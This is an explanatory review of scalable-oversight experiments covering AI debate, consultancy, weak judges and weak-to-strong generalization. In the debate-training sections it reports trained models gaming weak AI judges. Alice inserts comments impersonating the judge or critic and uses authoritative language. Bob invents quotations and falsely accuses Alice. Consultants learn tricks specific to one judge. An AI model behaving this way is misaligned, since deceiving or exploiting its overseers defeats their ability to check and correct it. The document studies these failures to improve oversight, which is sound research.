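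Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. Their most common reason for choosing the wrong answer in a debate, present in 67% of these cases, was that the debater on the correct side had picked poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy further. Longer debates did not help the model judges, which were most accurate after one or two rounds.

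Khan and colleagues caution that their trend may depend partly on RLHF, which had trained the debaters towards honesty and so could have made the correct side easier for them to argue. They don't know whether debate would work with deceptive models. The trend was also weaker when the model that selected the arguments had different preferences from the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, returned to training debaters. Its debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote two speeches at each turn, and the researchers played the debate out from both. They then trained the model to favour the speech that had left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the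 two previous studies.

Debate training made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, the first reported case in which training models to win debates improved the judge's accuracy. Neither the judge nor the debaters learned from correct answers during that stage. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. The debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that worked on one judge.

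### Is consultancy too weak a comparison?

Debate beats consultancy in most of these studies, but the size of its lead depends on how strong a baseline consultancy is. The consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer will score 50%, regardless of the consultant's knowledge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that GPT-4-Turbo, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study, agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Much of debate's 22-point lead with that judge may therefore reflect its tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. Human judges are less gullible, and with them the lead was 10 points.

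Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge partly to remove this tendency, and they built two stronger versions of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees what the other has written. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was:

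| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate had a nine-point lead over a single consultant, and seven of those points remain when two experts argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. The other two points may not come from rebuttals either, because debaters and consultants were trained differently. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as informative to the judge as two-round debates. The judge here benefited mainly from hearing a case for each side, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because an opponent can expose a lie.

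The opponent can still be useful. Training against one may have taught the debaters to rely on evidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet judges learned less from them. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. If Debater B were the only expert on Captain Marr's ship, the judge could ask whether anyone mentions the tanks, and B could answer with another genuine line about the needle. The judge would have no way to know what B had left out.

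Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half of the time. Asking such a model directly may then be the most relevant comparison. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the story, a higher rate than the judges' average accuracy after debates in any of these studies. Anyone who trusted the model would do better to accept its answer than to judge a debate. Debate is useful only if the model might mislead its overseer, and the studies create that risk by assigning false answers.

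In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in a 2024 post, the untrusted model chooses which answer to defend, so the protocol falls between these extremes. When the judge can't see the story, open consultancy would probably beat debate if the consultant is honest, since the consultant would usually choose correctly and the judge would only need to agree. But a deceptive consultant could choose the wrong answer every time, which could make open consultancy worse than single consultancy.

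### Evidence that debaters cannot fake

The check on quotations gives the judge something to rely on when both debaters may be lying. Without it, Debater B could invent a scene in which Marr measures the empty tanks, Debater A could only reply that the scene does not exist, and the judge could not tell who was right. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only where debaters can provide verified evidence.

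They measured how much the judge depends on quotations by running debates with only quotations, only arguments, and both. GPT-4-Turbo judged least accurately when it saw only arguments and most accurately when it saw only quotations, because the arguments gave the dishonest debater a chance to mislead it. Consultancy showed the same pattern. In a survey of the human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

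The software that verifies quotations can only confirm that the words occur in the story, not which interpretation of them is right. One question in the two-round study by Parrish and colleagues concerns an alien ship that has captured some humans and wants to deliver them unharmed. The correct answer is that it is taking them to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it is taking them to bounty hunters. Both writers cited the same line, in which the ship explains that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The writer defending the correct answer took the line as a plain statement of the ship's purpose. The other argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, who typically want their captives unharmed.

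Fiction also makes verified evidence unusually strong, because the story is the only source of truth about its events, so a narrator's statement that the tanks are full settles the matter. A quotation from a scientific paper, however, can be accurate even when the claim is false, and a judge might need to know the rest of the literature to notice. Khan and colleagues suggest that other fields could use other forms of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. These would give judges verified evidence about claims that someone can test, but would help less with what Khan and colleagues call parametric knowledge, which a model absorbed in training and may be unable to trace to any source.

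Michael and colleagues also note that their debaters could settle a question by revealing a few lines. But some knowledge, such as a specialist's intuition or a native speaker's sense of grammar, comes from patterns across thousands of cases. A superhuman model might recognise that a proposed drug is dangerous but be unable to point to a short piece of evidence that would convince a person. The judge would then have to trust the model's own account, which the quotations were meant to make unnecessary.

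### A lack of access or a lack of ability

The most serious objection to the design is that the debaters' only advantage over the judge is having read the story, and the judge could answer the question if it read the story too. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment with a model judge, the judge and the debaters were all GPT-4-Turbo, and the judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 92.5% when it was given the text. In the training study by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was a much more capable model than the debaters.

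The experiments may therefore measure how well two advocates retrieve evidence from a long text. This fits the findings that quotations helped judges more than arguments did, that honest debaters lost mainly because they chose the wrong quotations, and that replies to the opponent made little difference. It also fits the contrast with the early failures, which Michael and colleagues had blamed on short debates, passive judges and judges' access to the story. Later judges gained nothing from asking questions, and one-round debates worked as well as longer ones when judges could not see the story. That leaves access as the most likely explanation, and debate may have helped only when judges had no other way to get at the text. However, the studies also differed in their judges, debaters and comparisons.

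Retrieval is part of oversight. A model may have read more documents than a person could read in a lifetime, and an overseer who sees only selected pages needs some assurance that nobody has hidden other relevant ones. Two advocates with opposite interests can provide it. But hiding a story from a judge does not weaken the judge's reasoning. Once Debater A has quoted the line about the broken needle, anyone can see why it matters, whereas an overseer of a superhuman model might have every relevant page and still not understand why one of them settles the question.

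Khan and colleagues accept that future models may differ from their overseers in reasoning or other skills, but they hid the text mainly for a practical reason. They had tried designs without hidden information, and debate had not worked with the models of the time. In one such design, GPT-4 both debated and judged, with the same information in each role. On nine of ten standard benchmarks, the judge was less accurate after a debate than GPT-4 was with the best simple prompting method. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the hard science questions of GPQA, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case.

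Khan and colleagues also tried an ability gap, with Claude 2 judging debates between GPT-4 debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the arguments than on its own, and the researchers suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from them. A judge with the same information as the debaters can also ignore the debate and rely on its own opinion, whereas a judge that can't see the story has to use what the debaters provide. Hiding the story also let the researchers use the best available model as the judge.

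Another obstacle was that, on factual or mathematical questions, a model assigned the wrong answer would often concede or admit the error in its own argument. This makes the judge's task easy, but a dishonest model would not make such admissions. Long stories reduced the problem because they nearly always contain some passage that seems to support the wrong answer.

These are good reasons to begin with hidden stories, but they don't show that success there will carry over to other kinds of gap. The failed attempts are some evidence that it will not, though they used only prompting, with no debate training. Kenton and colleagues later found, similarly, that debate helped on reading comprehension with a hidden text but less on other tasks. Radhakrishnan thought ability gaps were probably closer to the situation overseers will eventually face, and that information gaps were easier to get working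 with the models of 2023. Khan and colleagues recommended trying a weaker judge again with the next generation of models.

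## Weak language models judging stronger ones

An ability gap has to come from skill or knowledge, because the judge sees the same material as the debaters. With language models on both sides, researchers can create one in several ways:

- They appoint a smaller model to judge a larger one, usually from the same family.
- They appoint an older model to judge its successor, as a company might use last year's model to check this year's.
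- They give the debaters a tool, such as a calculator, and withhold it from the judge.
- They stop the judge from using a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- They handicap the strong model instead, for example by cutting its chain of thought short, so that it has room to improve during training.

These methods weaken the judge in different ways. A smaller model tends to know less and be worse at reasoning and following other models' arguments. A judge without a chain of thought keeps its knowledge but can't work through a long calculation. A judge without a calculator is weaker only at arithmetic, and could catch up if given one.

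### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues compared information gaps with ability gaps in one study. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro filled all the debater and consultant roles in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers turned nine datasets into two-option questions and drew 128 from each.

The three tasks that hid a text from the judge were a set of yes-or-no questions about short articles, a version of GPQA with a text that explains the answer, and QuALITY. The five that hid nothing were MMLU, GPQA without the text, TruthfulQA, school mathematics and artificial logic puzzles. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

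Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The table compares a judge who has read a debate with the same judge answering alone, without the article, which is a harder comparison for debate.

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
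| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, debate made no significant difference. Where there was an article, every judge did best by simply reading it.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result provides little evidence about oversight of a stronger model. They therefore rely mostly on the two judges of intermediate capability, which debate helped slightly or not at all when no information was hidden from them. On this reading, debate can help only a judge that is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them.

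Giving the judges a chain of thought did not help and often made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only slightly. There was little difference between debaters on the tasks with nothing hidden, where the judge could see the whole problem and so depended less on what it was told.

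The results favour debate more clearly when the strong model argues for the answer it prefers. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong. In the corresponding form of debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, the judge was much better at noticing when the model was wrong and somewhat worse at accepting when it was right. This may be a good trade-off for training, because a judge that accepts a model's mistakes will reinforce them. However, Kenton and colleagues made this comparison by selecting existing conversations in which the assigned answer happened to match the model's preference, rather than by running new ones.

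### A gap made with a calculator

An overseer's accuracy depends partly on how often the strong model argues for a wrong answer, which the experimenters decide. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) considers an imaginary judge that believes whatever it hears. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score over 90% without overseeing anything.

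They propose to measure instead how much a protocol rewards honesty. They run each question twice. The strong model, which they call the agent, argues once for the true answer and once for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is then:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the agent argues for that one. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, ASD is about 0.29. For the gullible judge, both probabilities are 1 and ASD is 0, because the agent scores as well by lying as by telling the truth.

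For their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant based on squared errors, which simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics problems. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Expressed as the average difference between the two probabilities, the results were:

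| Protocol | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Judge's own opinion, agent ignored | 62 points |
| One argument from the agent | 61 points |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 68 to 71 points |

Debate did best, but it beat a judge that ignored the agent by less than ten points. Consultancy's poor result suggests that the judge was easier to manipulate when it could talk to the agent.

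The calculator contributed little, if anything, to the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the agents, also wrote the wrong answers. It was instructed to base them on conceptual mistakes, because an agent with a calculator was unlikely to add two numbers wrongly. A calculator can't settle whether a problem calls for adding or subtracting. The averages also combine agents with and without the calculator. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later experiments use tools such as code execution, web search and formal verification, which could settle the disputed point directly.

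### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues returned to the question with models from 2025 and 2026, and let each debater argue for its own view. One copy of the strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for that view. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

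The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests+ dataset and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. A program is correct if it passes its test cases, and a puzzle solution must match the hidden grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the same verdict. The F1 for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

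The five pairings, with the share of problems that each model could solve on its own, gave these results:

| Task | Strong model (solves) | Judge (solves) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
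| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Of the five differences, only the three large gains are statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original wording told the judge to be sceptical, which led it to reject many correct solutions and weakened the baseline. With simpler instructions, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink too.

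In the three pairings that gained, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones at roughly the same rate. On code, consultancy still did worse than debate after a second independent consultant was added. In the hidden-text experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. A judge that can already see the solution seems to benefit more from criticism of it than from hearing both cases.

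Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that were met in the pairings with a gain but not in the others: the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

A model that solves problems better than the judge is not necessarily better at evaluating solutions. The strong models all classified solutions more accurately (76 to 91% correct) than they solved problems (60 to 74%). But in both pairings without a gain, the judge was already about as accurate as the critic when the judge saw only the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so on average they could add little or nothing to the judge's accuracy.

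The researchers reviewed the judges' written verdicts to see whether they had done their own checking. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that gained checked in 78 to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. With a critic, these two judges mostly summarised its remarks.

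In a blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem on which the critic changed the verdict. The program had to build a tree of n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. But the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then contains all n nodes, and the other n − 1 subtrees contain one node each. Without the critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

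In another case from the post, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. The judge made a table of checks that included this case, but the table relied on a special rule that wasn't in the code, and the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. So a judge can appear to verify a claim without doing so.

In both examples, the critic's opening message contained all the judge needed. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges that benefited, which gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99% of the time. A single independent critique may therefore be enough when nobody trains the models on the verdicts.

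### What five pairings can establish

Elasky and colleagues caution that their explanation is only a hypothesis that fits five pairings. Both conditions failed on the same two pairings, so these data don't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairings that gained were also the most capable ones, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Elasky and colleagues write in their paper that the judge's raw ability does not predict whether debate helps. In the June 2026 version of their post, which adds a mathematics task, they write that debate helps once the weak judge is above a threshold of capability. Both statements can be true if the threshold applies to the judge's ability to check arguments rather than to solve the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and did not. Kenton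 and colleagues' result for Gemma 7B also fits this explanation.

The judges that improved ended up within three points of their critics' macro-F1, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A judge is useful because a critic might be dishonest, but the critics here could give their own verdicts and had no incentive to mislead. The experiments show that a good judge can benefit from an honest critic, but not how well it would resist a dishonest one.

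In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic and judge came from the same model family in every pairing. A commenter suggested that the critic may therefore miss the same errors as the judge. If so, a critic from another family might find different errors. The researchers replied that they would test this.

### Letting the debaters agree

Another way to help a weak judge that can't follow an argument is to give it less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) replaces the contest between debaters with a discussion. Two strong models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the specific premise or step that the dispute depends on. Over up to five turns, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the conversation and then answers.

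They tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models initially answered correctly. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
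| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate scored only 49.2%. A judge could have scored 50% by picking a consultant at random, since one of the two was always right. A judge that always accepted Claude's or Kimi's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than it did after the discussions. With GPT-4o and Claude, the discussions also worked less well than two separate arguments.

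The gain over debate was largest for the weakest judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, the gain averaged 6.3 points for the judge that scored lowest on its own on each dataset. For the two stronger judges, debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The researchers compared the judges using only this pair of consultants because the judges hardly differed in ability on the other pair's questions.

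Jiang and colleagues derive a formula that helps explain the result. Leaving out small error terms, it is:

judge's accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge then chooses correctly)

The consultants agreed by the end in at least 96% of cases, so the second part of the formula hardly mattered. When they agreed, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge's ability made little difference because the judge rarely had to choose between conflicting answers.

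Jiang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a weak judge can verify a consensus more easily than it can settle a dispute. But the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers, so it did little verification. The consultants sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, and the judge provided almost no protection against this. Disagreement resolution is a promising way to combine two strong models' knowledge if, as the researchers assume, the consultants are broadly honest and follow their instructions. Two dishonest models could simply agree, and the overseer would lose the opponent that debate was meant to provide.

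### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that does well with ordinary models may do worse once models learn what persuades it. Selecting among a model's answers previews this effect with little compute. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) optimised a proposer against a judge by selecting from up to 20 attempts at each of ten programming questions. Without a critic, stronger selection made the proposer win more often and give fewer correct answers. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Optimising the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain, but a test with only ten questions was unlikely to detect a small one.

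*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, used full training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model replaces the human raters of RLHF. The strong model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed throughout the experiment.

The strong model took both roles in a debate over competition-style mathematics problems. It solved each problem as Alice, then critiqued her solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Each role had a chain of thought that neither the other player nor the judge could read. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded the model for being right.

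On problems kept out of training, the peak accuracies were:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. This measure is similar to the PGR of Burns and colleagues, but its baseline is the score of the strong model trained without a critic rather than the weak model's score. The gain was only two points. The result for training on correct answers comes from a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the comparison by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

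The difference later in training matters more in practice. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. An experimenter with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but developers working on tasks without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked.

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by the 60% mark. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop the same habits when she faced Bob, though she still took shortcuts.

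### The critic can exploit the judge too

Bob's reward depends on the judge as much as Alice's does. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticism. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward for exceeding the limit. They believe that debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in a way like this. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

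The instructions to Bob mattered little. One version told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. With either version, training led Bob to point out real gaps and also to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training also overrode that instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They consider this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal a model acquired in training.

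They also trained Bob on correct answers, with Alice held fixed. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict, and either problem would limit how much a critic's knowledge helps. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge showed a similar limit when it dismissed a correct objection.

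### Weakening the judge or the strong model

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, and the strong model started training slightly below that. The researchers chose the strong model because it had more potential, and it soon overtook the judge, but even at its debate peak of 74.7% it was only eight points ahead. For much of training, the judge could therefore solve about two thirds of the problems itself and compare answers, which an overseer of a superhuman model could not do.

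In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, Alice exploited this judge sooner. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and a rebuttal by Alice slowed it further. With all three turns, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the unweakened judge.

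The rebuttal gave no advantage with the unweakened judge, matching Elasky and colleagues' result. It may help when the judge depends heavily on the debaters and the critic has learned to bluff. In the two-turn debates with the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but Alice also resorted to capital letters and accusations. The researchers call this only tentative evidence for longer debates.

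A related experiment handicapped the strong model instead. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics against a weaker judge. According to the DeepMind researchers, the strong model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, could already solve nearly all of an easier dataset, and the judge could already evaluate most solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the chain of thought to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which gave the model room to improve. Its solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

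The handicap affects what a model must learn in order to improve. A model that already knows how to solve a problem may only need to fit its reasoning into 768 tokens, whereas the DeepMind model had to get better at harder mathematics. If the judge can already evaluate nearly every solution, a critic has little to add and can earn reward mainly by confusing it. These differences may explain why Wells and colleagues found that the judge became easier to exploit while the DeepMind team reported an improvement. But the models, datasets and training methods also differed, and no one has varied the handicap separately. The DeepMind team also saw the critic take over until they introduced word limits, so in both experiments an opponent alone was not enough to keep the debate honest.

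### Small gaps between similar models

These designs resemble human oversight of superhuman models more closely than designs that hide a text from the judge. The judge's disadvantage is at least partly a lack of skill, so it can fail to understand an argument even when it has all the evidence. The training experiments also let the strong model learn from the judge's verdicts, which revealed impersonation and bluffing that experiments with untrained debaters had given little reason to expect.

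The capability gaps between the judges and the stronger models remain modest. On code, the strong models solved 8 to 14 percentage points more problems than their judges. The gaps on the puzzles were wider, at 32 and 50 points, but even Gemini 3 Flash could check a proposed rule against the examples it was given.

The judge and the strong model also learned from similar data, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments and the DeepMind study they came from the same developer. This could bias the results either way. A critic that shares the judge's blind spots would be less useful than an independent one, but if the two models reason alike, the judge might follow the critic's arguments more easily than a person would follow a superhuman model's. The DeepMind team acknowledges that a human overseer might fail in different ways, but points out that a company may well use its previous model to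 supervise the next one. A judge from the same family is close to that case.

The choice of tasks probably favours debate. A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can trace what happens, whereas a critic of a research plan may only be able to say that an assumption looks doubtful. Even in mathematics, there is not always a decisive objection. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through reasoning that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from recent months that they were unlikely to have seen. A critic could expose the bad reasoning without showing that the answer was wrong. The DeepMind judge had the same difficulty because it was told to assess only the final answer. If it noticed a flaw in Alice's reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict. Elasky and colleagues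 plan to grade individual steps against a marking scheme, which would give the critic smaller claims to attack.

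## Small models training large ones

The DeepMind experiment used a weak judge's verdicts to train a stronger model, and a critic helped the judge reach them. An older design trains a large model on a small model's labels, without a critic or arguments. Burns and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in December 2023 as an analogy for people training a superhuman model.

The large model could learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and would then be no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model has already learned a great deal before this training begins. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some ability to judge whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to show the model which of its abilities to apply, without teaching it anything new. Researchers call this eliciting the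 model's knowledge. When the large model ends up better than its supervisor, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

### Training on another model's guesses

Suppose the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The experiment has five steps:

1. The experimenters split the questions in half and train a small model on the correct labels for the first half.
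2. The small model labels the second half. For each proposed answer it gives a probability, such as 70%, that the answer is correct.
3. A large model, the student, trains on these labels.
4. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.
5. The experimenters test all three models on new questions and calculate PGR, the share of the gap that the student has closed.

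The models came from the GPT-4 family and had gone through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Since the design needs no human participants, researchers can repeat an experiment quickly with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key.

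Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. The first was answering questions with two possible answers, which they made from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred, using data that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

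| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% across small gaps | Recovers less |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little or no improvement |

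Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. But reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, gave the poorest results, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly for superhuman models without new techniques. They raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which response the raters had preferred. PGR reached 30 to 40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only with the correct labels.

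Even a high PGR here would leave part of the problem untested. Burns and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted human preferences, but did not train a chatbot against it. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still have weak spots that a chatbot would find during training, as Alice found weak spots in the DeepMind judge.

A positive PGR does not prove that the weak labels helped, because PGR compares the student with its supervisor and not with what the student could do before training on those labels. In the chess experiments, some large students trained on a much weaker model's labels played worse than the same large model without that training, and PGR can still be positive in such cases.

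### The confidence loss

When the gap was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. It had begun to learn its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to pick up what the supervisor was trying to do without copying its mistakes, so they changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Their auxiliary confidence loss gives weight to the student's own opinion:

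L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question with a proposed answer, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's probability rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The weight α determines how much f̂_t(x) counts.

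The formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the two predictions, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, the student gives it 90%, and α is 0.75. Ordinary training uses the supervisor's 0.3 as the target, which teaches the student to reject the answer. With the confidence loss and a threshold below 90%, the student's prediction is rounded up to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student learns to accept the answer.

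Burns and colleagues increased α from zero to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels dominated at the start. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the damage from training too long. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones added 15 points of PGR under ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and it did not help on some datasets.

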